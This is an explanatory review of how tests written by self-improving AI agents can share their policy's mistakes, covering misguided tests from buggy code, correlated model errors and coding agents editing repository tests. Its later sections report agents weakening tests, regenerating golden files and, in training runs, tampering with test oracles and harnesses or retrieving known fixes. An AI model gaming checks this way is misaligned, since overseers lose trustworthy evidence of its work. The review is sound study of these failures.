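# Self-written tests that share a policy's mistakes

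## What a test assumes, and how it can share a policy's mistake

A self-improving agent is an AI system that repeatedly changes the software it acts with and keeps the changes that appear to help. That software, the *policy*, may be a game controller, a set of pricing rules or a trained model. In many such systems, a language model proposes each change by editing code, while its own weights stay fixed. The agent needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones, and no human can write a new specification after every edit, so the agent commonly writes the tests too. A *self-written test* is one that an agent writes to check its own policy.

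*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. At the start of a round, the system holds an accepted policy π and accepted tests T, together called the *incumbent*. The agent reads both, along with the results of earlier rounds, and submits a *candidate* consisting of a new policy π′ and new tests T′. The system runs T′ on π′ to obtain a self-score. In the simplest version of the loop, that score alone decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent.

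A high self-score can have several causes. The policy may have improved, the new tests may use easier cases or measure something narrower than the task, or the tests may share what Guo and colleagues call the candidate policy's "own mistaken assumption". In their experiments with agents that write programs to play Atari games, self-scores stayed high while a hidden evaluation often showed poor play.

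### Inputs and oracles

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input and o is an *oracle*, the source of the right answer. For example, if a shop ships orders of 50 or more for free, a test might give the shop's software an order of 200 and expect free shipping. The order of 200 is the input, and the oracle is whatever the expectation of free shipping came from.

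A computer can generate test inputs by the million, but the right answers are harder to produce. Telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input is called the *test oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications, describes decades of progress in generating inputs automatically and much less progress in judging the outputs.

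The survey sorts oracles by where they get their information, and some of them help little in the shop example. Suppose the policy ships an order for free only if the total is *greater than* 50, when an order of exactly 50 should also ship for free.

- An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. This policy never crashes.
- A derived oracle takes its answers from something already at hand. Regression testing, for instance, treats the previous version of a program as the authority on existing behaviour. If the previous version also had "greater than 50", the derived answer for an order of 50 is "charge for shipping".
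- Another kind of derived oracle checks a relation between several runs. "A larger order never pays more for shipping" is a sensible relation here, and the faulty policy satisfies it.
- A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the software should do. The shop has only an English sentence, so somebody has to read "50 or more" and read it correctly.

Barr and colleagues say in their survey that a human is the last source of oracle information when nothing else is adequate. In the self-improvement loop, the agent takes the human's place, and the same agent that misread the sentence when writing the policy reads it again to write the test. Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with first identifying the need to separate the tester from the developer, but in the loop one agent does both jobs.

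### Four suites for one shipping rule

Here are four test suites an agent might have for the shipping rule. The faulty policy gives free shipping only above 50, and the repaired policy gives it at 50 or above.

| Suite | What it expects | Faulty policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10 and 49 pay; 50, 51 and 200 ship free | Fails at 50 | Passes |
| Weakened | 10 and 49 pay; 51 and 200 ship free | Passes | Passes |
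| Narrowed | 10 pays; 200 ships free | Passes | Passes |
| Shared mistake | 10, 49 and 50 pay; 51 and 200 ship free | Passes | Fails at 50 |

*Test weakening* means removing or loosening a check so that more behaviour passes, as when the agent saw a failure at 50 and deleted the case. *Test narrowing* means keeping the checks strict but applying them only to easy or unrepresentative inputs, such as 10 and 200. The expected results for those inputs are correct, but any plausible misreading of the rule would also produce them.

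The last suite contains a *shared mistaken assumption*, one wrong belief about the task built into both the policy and its tests. Two terms from Barr and colleagues describe precisely how it is worse than the weakened and narrowed suites. They call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. "Right" here is defined by a *ground truth*, an imagined oracle that always gives the correct answer and that nobody has outside trivial cases. If we apply these terms to whole suites instead of single behaviours, the weakened and narrowed suites are unsound but complete, because they accept the faulty policy but would also accept the repaired one if the agent found it. The suite with the shared mistake is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the faulty policy and rejects the repaired one.

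The suite with the shared mistake also shows no obvious sign of a problem. Weakening leaves a deleted line in the version history, and a reviewer can spot narrowing by asking which inputs are missing. But the suite with the shared mistake has the same five inputs as the faithful one, including the boundary, and differs only in one expected value. The two suites therefore score the same on any measure of how much of the input range or the code they exercise.

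Mutation analysis does no better. A tester makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them make the suite fail, on the theory that a strong suite will fail when the program changes. If the tester changes "greater than 50" in the faulty policy to the correct rule, "50 or more", the suite fails, and the tester records a caught fault even though the change fixed the policy.

A rule about edits cannot settle the matter either. Suppose the shop raises its threshold to 60. The test at 50 must now change from "ships free" to "pays". A day earlier, the same edit would have turned the faithful suite into the mistaken one. Barr and colleagues treat such cases separately, as "changed requirements", because the new oracle has to contradict the old one instead of adding to it. Whether the edit maintains the suite or damages it depends on what the shop wants, which the test file does not record.

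### The chance that an error gets through

An error survives if the policy is wrong and the tests fail to notice. In symbols:

P(undetected error) = P(policy wrong) × P(tests miss it | policy wrong)

The bar means "given that". Weakening, narrowing and shared mistakes all act on the second factor.

An invented example shows how much that factor matters. Suppose an agent misreads the shipping rule 10% of the time when it writes the policy. Its tests always include an order of 50, so they miss the error only if they contain the same misreading. If the agent rereads the rule for the tests and independently misreads it the same way 10% of the time, the chance of an undetected error is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the tests instead copy the policy's misreading 80% of the time, the chance is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%.

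The copying case would also look better to the agent. Assume that the tests contain the misreading in 10% of all proposals in both cases. With independent readings, policy and tests agree in 82% of proposals, with both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. With copying, they agree in 96%, with both right in 88% and both wrong in 8%. The agent sees fewer failing runs but ships eight times as many errors. An accept rule based on self-written tests selects for agreement, which is weaker evidence of correctness when the two readings are less independent.

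An old debate about reliable software bears on how independent a test is of the policy it checks. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and trusting the majority. Some argued that two versions could even replace manual checking of outputs, since two programs were unlikely to contain the same fault. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs determined whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran them on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

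Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. The failure counts in the paper imply that independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected beforehand that failures would not be independent, and gave the "incorrect treatment of boundary conditions" as an example of a mistake that people make in common, which is also the shop's mistake. One of the shared faults they found was similar. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

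The study covered only one application, and most of the programmers were students with little experience outside their degrees. It also compared pairs of programs, whereas the loop pairs a program with a test. But different people wrote those programs separately. When a single agent writes both the program and the test in one sitting, its mistakes are probably at least as correlated.

Programs written by language models show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes one problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct ways. Most of the failures had the same root cause. The programs relied on global heuristics where the problem required reasoning about the structure of the input, so they were less diverse than their different symptoms suggested.

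*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) directly measures the second factor in the formula. The researchers collected faulty programs that language models had written and had models write tests for the same tasks. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written independently of it. In the formula's terms, the chance of a miss rose from 75% to 86%, a much smaller increase than the invented jump from 10% to 80%. These rates are not typical, because the researchers deliberately kept faults that few reference tests expose. The independent tests may also have shared misreadings with the code, since a model can misread a task description the same way twice without seeing its earlier answer.

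If a model rarely misreads its specification, its tests have few misreadings to share. Sion and April gave a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three small services to build from precise specifications, and its final program passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. The model's own tests were incomplete, however, because it implemented subtle interactions correctly and then did not test them. When Sion and April planted 46 faults, these tests detected 85% on average. The same model detected 95% when it wrote tests in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the code. A model from another provider, also in a fresh context, detected 85%, but the study compared only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of ability. Clear specifications and a fresh context both seem to help, but the experiment could not show whether a fresh context keeps tests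 from sharing a misreading, because no misreading occurred.

### No intent to cheat

When a self-written test shares a policy's mistake, the mechanism differs from that of *reward hacking*, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to reward coding agents in training, uses "reward hacking" for cases where the agent actively exploits a weakness, for example by fetching the real fix from the internet. It separates these from passive cases, where wrong solutions pass because the tests are badly designed.

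In the shop, an agent that exploits the faithful suite could hard-code free shipping for the three totals 50, 51 and 200. It would pass every test but charge shipping on an order of 75. Each test in the suite would still be correct, and one more case from the same source would reveal the cheating. With a shared mistake, the agent writes the rule as it understands it, checks it at the boundary, and finds no error. There is no cheating to detect, and a more honest agent would do the same. More cases from the same source would not help, because the source is wrong about 50.

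Guo and colleagues argue that, over the whole loop, an agent that merely tries to raise its self-test accuracy, without explicitly cheating, can end up with rising scores and falling performance. Sion and April go further and say that the policy and the test can share a misreading without any optimization pressure, because the agent only has to misread one sentence and use that reading in both.

Repeating the loop can entrench the mistake through *co-adaptation*, in which the policy and tests change to fit each other rather than the task. Suppose that in a later round the agent happens to write "50 or more". The test at 50 now fails, and the agent can either revert the policy or change the test. If it trusts its tests, as it usually should, it reverts the policy. Next it adds a message to the basket page telling customers how much more to spend for free shipping. The message reads "add 1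 more" for an order of 50, and the agent writes a test for that too. Correcting the policy would now break two tests instead of one.

*Verifier drift* is a gap that grows over rounds between what the tests reward and what the task requires. A single wrong expectation that stays the same is not drift. The basket message is the start of drift because the error has spread from one expected value to a second feature. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related risk: if the same tasks are used to supply an agent's experience, select which updates it keeps and measure the final result, the evaluation can gradually come to fit its own evidence.

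Tests may still need to change. Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a model grows more capable, and that verification has to evolve with the model. In their work, however, engineers revised the checks and compared an automatic judge of test quality against human labels. The shop's agent has no such labels to compare its test at 50 with.

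## Tests written from faulty code

A coding agent often writes its tests after its program, with the program in view. If the program is wrong, the agent's language model may mistake what the code does for what it should do, and write a test that passes only if the behaviour is wrong. In the shop example, the model would read "greater than 50" in the code and write a test in which an order of exactly 50 is charged for shipping. The model can make this mistake even when it reads the English rule correctly, if it gives the code more weight than the rule. It can also make the mistake when it has no rule to read.

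### Early measurements

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this step, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. They took short Python problems from three benchmarks and kept the 470 that at least one model had got wrong. They asked 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write tests from five kinds of prompt. A test counted as correct if the benchmark's reference program passed it. The figures below are averages over the three benchmarks.

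| What the prompt contained | Correct tests | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 72% | 41% |
| Description and a correct program | 74% | 47% |
| Description and a wrong program | 47% | 38% |
| A correct program | 62% | 36% |
| A wrong program | 47% | 23% |

Giving models a wrong program was worse than giving them none. Models given both a wrong program and a description of the right behaviour wrote no more correct tests than models given only the wrong program. Llama 3 has identical figures in these two conditions on all three benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, but the result is the same without Llama 3. The description did help the tests catch faults.

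Most of the models' incorrect tests had a valid input but a wrong expected result. When GPT-4 was given the task description, this was true of at least about 97% of its incorrect tests on one benchmark.

Huang and colleagues also compared how models respond to their own programs and to programs from elsewhere. Replacing a correct program with a wrong one lowered test accuracy by 17 points when the programs came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written them. This would be encouraging for agents that test their own work, but results for individual models vary widely, from a 41-point drop to a 42-point rise on a single benchmark. The comparison also cancels out any misreading of the task that a model brings to both conditions, which is the kind of mistake a policy and its tests could share.

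There is less evidence from real projects. The researchers tried 993 tasks from Python repositories but kept only 41, because the models produced no correct tests for most tasks. On those 41, tests written from correct code caught 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for tests written from wrong code. These figures count only suites in which every test was correct. If individual correct tests count, as in the table above, the gap shrinks to 35% against 31%.

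To check whether wrong code misleads a model, the researchers counted the tests that the wrong program passed. It passed 35% of the tests written from its own code and 26% of those written from a correct program. This measure is flawed because a wrong program usually gives the right answer on most inputs, so it can pass good tests too. The shop's faulty policy, for example, handles an order of 200 correctly and should pass a test of that order.

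### The misguidance effect

A cleaner measure needs two versions of the same code, one with the bug and one without. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, 2026) used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the developers' fix for each. They selected 318 faulty methods from 17 projects and had 11 models from six companies write tests for them. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 13 configurations. The models date from 2025 and include Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4.

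The researchers ran every test on both versions of the method and sorted the tests by the outcome.

| Faulty version | Fixed version | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Misguided: it demands the bug |
| Fails | Passes | Effective: it exposes the bug |
| Passes | Passes | Valid, but it cannot tell the versions apart |
| Fails | Fails | It demands behaviour that neither version has |

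The *misguidance effect* is the tendency of faulty code to lead a model to write misguided tests. About 94% of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so most of the tests counted by the older measure were valid.

One of the misguided tests concerns a Java library method that compares two pieces of text. Java has several types of object that can hold text, including the ordinary String and the StringBuilder, which a program can modify. The method should return "equal" whenever the characters match, whatever the types. The faulty version uses String's own comparison, which returns "not equal" whenever the other object is not a String. A model that saw this code wrote a test comparing a String with a StringBuilder that held the same letters. This is the one kind of input that reveals the bug, but the model gave the faulty result, "not equal", as the expected one.

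With the faulty code in the prompt, an average configuration wrote 3,541 tests, of which 138 were misguided (they passed on the faulty code and failed on the fixed code) and 104 were effective (the reverse). With the fixed code in the prompt, it wrote 3,579 tests, of which 16 were misguided and 304 effective. Both kinds are rare because most tests don't exercise the bug. Among the tests that gave different results on the two versions, 57% were misguided when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with 5% when it had seen the fixed code.

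Developers can't prompt with the fixed code in practice, because if they had it, they would not need to find the bug. The comparison also does not show that the models understood the fixed code better. A model that writes tests to match whatever the code does, without judging whether the code is correct, would also produce misguided tests from faulty code and effective tests from fixed code.

Some of the results fit this account. Configurations that wrote many misguided tests from faulty code also tended to write many effective tests from fixed code, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this arises because some models write more tests overall, but the correlation between the share of tests that were misguided and the share that were effective is still 0.72. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models with a stronger grasp of code may be more easily misled by faulty code. Huang and colleagues,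 using older models and a different measure, had found no strong relation between a model's skill at writing programs and how easily wrong code misled it. Neither study gives a reason to expect that the problem will go away just because models get better.

The researchers also measured how probable three open models rated the finished tests, with each model scoring only tests from other companies' models. For DeepSeek-V3, a misguided test was about 10% more probable per token (roughly, per word fragment) with the faulty code in the prompt than with the fixed code, while an effective test was about 7% less probable. The other two models showed the same pattern. The faulty code therefore changes the probabilities a model gives to the same tests.

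### Replacing the code with a description of it

To keep faulty code from misleading the model, Zhao and colleagues first had the model write a *docstring*, a short description of what a method is meant to do, and then removed the code and had the model write tests from the docstring. In a more advanced version, the model looked for logical errors and missing safeguards before writing the docstring. The table gives the average number of tests per configuration, with shares of all tests in brackets.

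| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 174 (3.85%) | 138 (3.06%) |
| Faulty code and basic docstring | 146 (3.80%) | 122 (3.17%) |
| Neither code nor docstring | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) |
| Basic docstring only | 113 (2.69%) | 187 (4.50%) |
| Advanced docstring only | 87 (1.91%) | 230 (4.98%) |
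| Fixed code | 16 (0.46%) | 304 (8.51%) |

Extra information made little difference while the faulty code stayed in the prompt. Even an explicit instruction to find and correct bugs before writing the tests did not change the share of misguided tests. Removing the code without a replacement reduced misguided tests the most, but the model then had to guess what the method should do, and 43% of its tests passed on neither version. Providing only the docstring worked better overall. The advanced version more than doubled the number of effective tests, while the share of tests for behaviour found in neither version rose slightly, from 16% to 18%.

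Writing tests from docstrings also does little harm when the code is already right. On the fixed methods, these tests raised a false alarm 39% of the time, compared with 37% for tests written from the code, and they covered slightly more lines.

The results still fall well short of those from fixed code, because the docstring comes from the same faulty method and can repeat its bug. Two people checked the 318 advanced docstrings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 198 described the correct behaviour, 48 preserved the bug and 72 did neither. The model wrote misguided tests for 43 methods, and those 48 docstrings led to the tests for 24 of them. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, 66 docstrings preserved the bug and led to misguided tests for 23 of the 40 affected methods.

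A docstring can present a bug as intended behavior. In one project, a method builds the HTML for a tooltip, and the faulty version fails to escape special characters in the text. The basic docstring noted that the text should already be escaped, which made escaping the caller's job. With that docstring, the model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. The advanced docstring made escaping the method's job, and the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

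A model can infer the tooltip's intended behavior from general knowledge, because programmers widely agree that text needs escaping before it goes into HTML. It can't infer from general knowledge that the shop ships free at exactly 50. The projects in Defects4J are also public, so the models may have seen their tests in training. The researchers respond that docstrings improved every model's results, which suggests that the models were not just recalling tests. This is not conclusive, because asking what a well-known method is meant to do may help a model recall what it remembers of that method.

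The researchers also let the models revise their tests for three rounds, using the error messages from tests that had failed to run. The average configuration gained 32 misguided and 18 effective tests when it started from faulty code, compared with 18 misguided and 36 effective tests when it started from the docstring. The error messages helped the models write tests that run, but those tests can still check for the wrong behaviour.

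### Debugging with self-written tests

An agent in a self-improvement loop also runs its tests and edits the program when one fails, so errors can spread from the tests to the program as well. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this with four models in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Each model wrote a program for a problem and ten tests from the problem's description. If the program failed a test, the model saw the input, expected output and actual output, then revised the program.

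For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with the benchmark's own tests, which have correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of basic Python problems, before and after two rounds of debugging.

| Model | Before | With the benchmark's tests | With its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
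| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 84.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

All four models improved when they debugged with the benchmark's tests, so they were able to use good feedback. Debugging with tests they wrote themselves left all four worse than if they had never debugged.

About 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's HumanEval tests were right. But one wrong output is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59% of its ten-test suites were entirely correct. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 34% (the unrounded per-test accuracy raised to the tenth power). The errors were therefore concentrated on the same problems, as one would expect if a single misunderstanding caused errors in several tests. With 20 tests per problem, the share of fully correct suites fell to 48%.

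On the basic problems, programs that failed a self-written test were more often correct than wrong. In one case, GPT-4o had written a correct function, but its own test expected 1 where the specification required 4. The model then reinterpreted the problem to fit the test and broke the function. Because the function now matched the test, a loop that accepts changes based on self-written tests would record the change as progress.

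Self-written tests were more useful on harder problems, where more of the first programs were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when the feedback was only that its program had failed. The other three models did not improve overall. Including details of the failed test usually made results worse, because they contained the wrong expected output.

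Chen and colleagues had more success when they showed the model a test input and a trace of the program's variables as it ran, but neither the expected output nor whether the program had passed. All four models then improved on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds. Results on the basic problems were mixed, with small gains for most models and a few losses. As with the docstrings, the benefit came from removing misleading material, in this case an expected output that might be wrong. But without an expected output, the model has to judge the trace by its own understanding of the task, and any misreading of the task would remain.

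### Does a different author help?

Hiding the code stops a test from copying the program's mistake directly, but a model that writes both the program and the test can still misread the description the same way twice. The obvious remedy is to have another author write the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the related idea of running several versions of a program to 1978. The practice was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because each version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the idea again.

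In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict. Yet Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, described the same programs as extremely reliable individually. A low failure rate for each author is therefore no evidence that two authors fail on different inputs.

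A second version still helps even when shared failures are ten times as common as independence predicts. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. With ten times as many shared failures, both fail on one input in 100,000, which is still 100 times less often than each program fails. But anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of ten.

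For language models, it helps to split the chance that a test misses an error. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer on some input, and a second model supplies the expected answer for the same input. The test misses the error if both models are wrong in the same way:

P(test misses | policy wrong) = P(tester wrong | policy wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

At the shop's boundary, the last factor is always 1, because the shop either charges shipping on an order of 50 or does not, so two authors who are both wrong must agree. A second author can help there only by being right. When there are many possible wrong answers, two wrong authors may disagree, which shows that there is a mistake.

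Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some of the excess may come from the questions themselves, because a plausible wrong option is likely to mislead any model.

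Choosing a model from another company helps somewhat, but how much depends on the data. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company raised two models' agreement in mistakes by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture raised it by about 8. On the Stanford leaderboard, a shared company added only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added over 5. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes even after the researchers controlled for company and other known characteristics.

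Models with different names can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they do not give the chance that an error gets through. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to that chance, the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one of them is wrong. Each model answers a question five times, and the measure pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other, so it also captures mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. According to the title, an estimate of how differently two models generate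 their answers predicts this shared failure. That would be a reason to measure diversity for each pair of models instead of inferring it from which companies made them.

Forecasting gives a third view. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have equally large errors with average correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of a single forecaster's error variance:

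(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For three forecasters with ρ = 0.77, the result is 0.85, so consulting all three models removes about 15% of the variance. If their errors were independent, it would remove 67%. At a correlation of 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives for human crowds, the reduction would be 53%. Forecasting probably overstates the problem for software tests, because an unexpected event pushes even careful forecasters' errors in the same direction, while a shipping rule involves no such surprises.

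### What a second model buys

A second model can catch mistakes that only the first makes, such as slips, gaps in its knowledge and habits from one company's training. None of the studies suggests that such mistakes are rare. Even on the Stanford leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose different answers 40% of the time. Disagreement helps people find cases to check, but it doesn't settle which model is right.

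Some of the benefit of using a second model may come from its fresh context. In Sion and April's experiment, the model that had written the code caught more planted faults from a fresh context than another company's model did. To get independent tests, an agent should probably start by keeping the code out of the prompt, which doesn't require a second model.

Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model as the judge and grading other models against its answers instead of the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge accepted wrong answers that it shared. The inflation was larger for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

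In a self-improvement loop, the second of these errors would become more important as the policy improved. A fixed tester might help while the policy was weaker, then begin to reject real improvements once the policy overtook it. Replacing the tester with a more accurate model would reduce these rejections, but the leaderboard evidence suggests that two highly accurate models would also share more of their remaining mistakes.

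Measuring how much a given pair's mistakes overlap requires correct answers from outside the pair. Kim and colleagues recommend using such answers to calibrate each combination of model and judge separately. For the shop, that means asking the owner what shipping should cost on a sample of orders, which must include one of exactly 50.

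## Coding agents that change the tests in a repository

An agent working on an existing software project usually finds tests, many of them written by people. It can run them, add to them and, unless somebody prevents it, edit or delete them. Weakening a test leaves a trace in the project's *diffs*, the line-by-line records of what each change added and removed. But a diff alone does not show whether an edit was legitimate.

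### Why correct changes break tests

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library that reads and prints web pages. Its developers changed the output layout so that a link or similar element at the start of a block goes on a new indented line even when blank space comes before it. The change was to one method, but it affected the tests in three ways.

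- Some tests failed because they compared the output with text in the old layout. The developers replaced the expected text.
- One test still passed, but only because it stripped out line breaks before comparing, so it could not detect the new layout. The developers made it compare the formatted output.
- No test covered the new behaviour directly, so the developers added one.

If an agent had broken the layout by accident and then replaced the expected text in the failing tests with whatever the library printed, its edits to those tests would look just like the developers' edits. Even a rule that tests may only be strengthened would not distinguish them, because the new expected text is neither stricter nor looser than the old. The best evidence that the developers' edits were legitimate is their message, which describes the layout they wanted.

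Running the tests on both versions of the code does not show whether an edited test is right either. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents keep tests up to date, counts an updated test as correct if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. Three of the agent set-ups succeeded on about 74% of tasks. The criterion works there because the code changes came from real projects, so the new code is presumably right. In the shop, an agent could change a correct "50 or more" to "greater than 50" and edit the test at 50 to match. The edited test would pass on the new code and fail on the old, so it would count as correct.

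Some tools therefore also use a written description of the change. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) mentions one, Testora, that uses such descriptions to detect behaviour a change has broken. In the shop example, a note from the owner to "raise the threshold to 60" would justify the new test. A note from the agent would be weaker evidence, since it could repeat the agent's misreading.

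A test can also become less useful without being edited, as the jsoup test that ignored line breaks did, and a diff of the tests won't show this. Shang and colleagues collected 314 code changes from 10 Java projects and asked seven combinations of agent and model to find the tests that needed work. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of affected tests that an agent found with the share of its choices that were right. Every combination scored between 46% and 49% overall, but the average was about 36% for tests that still passed. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired the ones that failed. In a self-improvement loop, an outdated test that still passes would keep adding to the self-score.

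### Test edits in pull requests

A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can review before merging. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 had traces of a coding agent. They compared pull requests with and without these traces that were of similar size and from the same project. Pooling all the projects hid most of the difference between the two groups, because agents were more common in projects that tested less.

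Within a typical project, 55% of pull requests with agents changed test code, compared with 46% of those without. The agents mainly added tests. Among pull requests that changed tests, those with agents were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. Editing fewer existing tests gives agents fewer chances to weaken them, but it may also leave more outdated tests in place.

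The researchers also counted the most obvious kind of weakening, in which an existing test loses all its explicit checks. This happened to 458 of the 57,858 tests modified in pull requests with agents (0.79%) and 1,658 of the 336,752 modified in other pull requests (0.49%). The difference is weak evidence that agents weaken tests more often, because a few pull requests account for most of the cases. According to the statistical model, agents removed all of a test's checks less often than developers did in most projects, but clearly more often in seven. Some of these tests may have kept their checks in a shared helper method, which the count ignores. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more than developers do.

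Their count also misses subtler edits. If an agent changes an expected value, the method records one check removed and one added, whatever the reason for the change. The study covers only merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst cases.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agents' fixes for slow code. A correct fix of this kind usually shouldn't change the program's results, but 472 of the 1,259 fixes changed at least one test file. Of the 2,223 test files involved, 69% were existing files the agents modified and 24% were new. Few fixes removed tests.

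Many of the modified files were *golden files*, which store the output that a test treats as correct. Most of the test files that OpenAI's agent Codex changed were golden files it had regenerated in a single project. To regenerate a golden file, the agent runs the new program and saves its output as the correct answer. This is reasonable if the output was supposed to change. For example, a faster program may produce different intermediate code. But the expected output now comes from the program being tested, so the test will pass even if that output is wrong.

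New tests can be weak too. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2% showed weak or no explicit signs of a check. Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the tests agents added had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those developers added. The two figures measure different things, because Banik classified changes to files and grouped weak checks with missing ones, while Milanese and colleagues looked at complete new tests and accepted any explicit check. Most new tests therefore seem to check something, though the check may be weak.

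*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests, compared with 28% for other contributors to the same projects. A *mock* is a stand-in for a real component, and whoever writes the test chooses how it behaves. Mocks are often useful, but an agent that misunderstands the real component can build that misunderstanding into both the program and the mock.

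### Tampering in training runs

Merged pull requests don't show what an agent tried and abandoned. *The Verification Horizon* analyzes complete runs by Qwen-Turbo, a model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, on coding tasks used for training. Each task came from a real pull request, which the researchers split into the fix and its tests. The agent received the project as it was before the fix, and the tests helped determine whether the task counted as resolved.

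An automated reviewer labelled each run from a record of its commands, edits and network use. One run could have several labels.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Test-oracle tampering: changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering: changing how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Visible-test overfitting: fitting the code to particular tests in view | 30.00% | 51.62% |
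| Evaluator-aware patching: choosing a change by guessing how grading works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Repository-history mining: looking for the fix in the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| External fix lookup: searching elsewhere for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Solution artifact retrieval: obtaining the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The labels cover more than deliberate weakening, so the 3.69% is not a rate of test weakening. In the paper's example of test-oracle tampering, the agent believed its instructions ruled out changes to the tests, but it added a new test file to reproduce a bug. This loosened no existing check. The example of harness tampering involves skipping tests on software versions that lack the necessary feature, and the researchers note that such skips can be legitimate.

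Runs with tampering succeeded less often than average, which makes sense if the tests that decide the result are kept where the agent can't change them. In the shop example, suppose the agent deletes its failing test for an order of 50, but the owner keeps a separate copy. The agent's remaining tests pass, but the policy still fails the owner's copy, so the deletion has only removed a useful warning. If the agent's tests decided whether to keep the policy, the same deletion would have turned a rejection into an acceptance.

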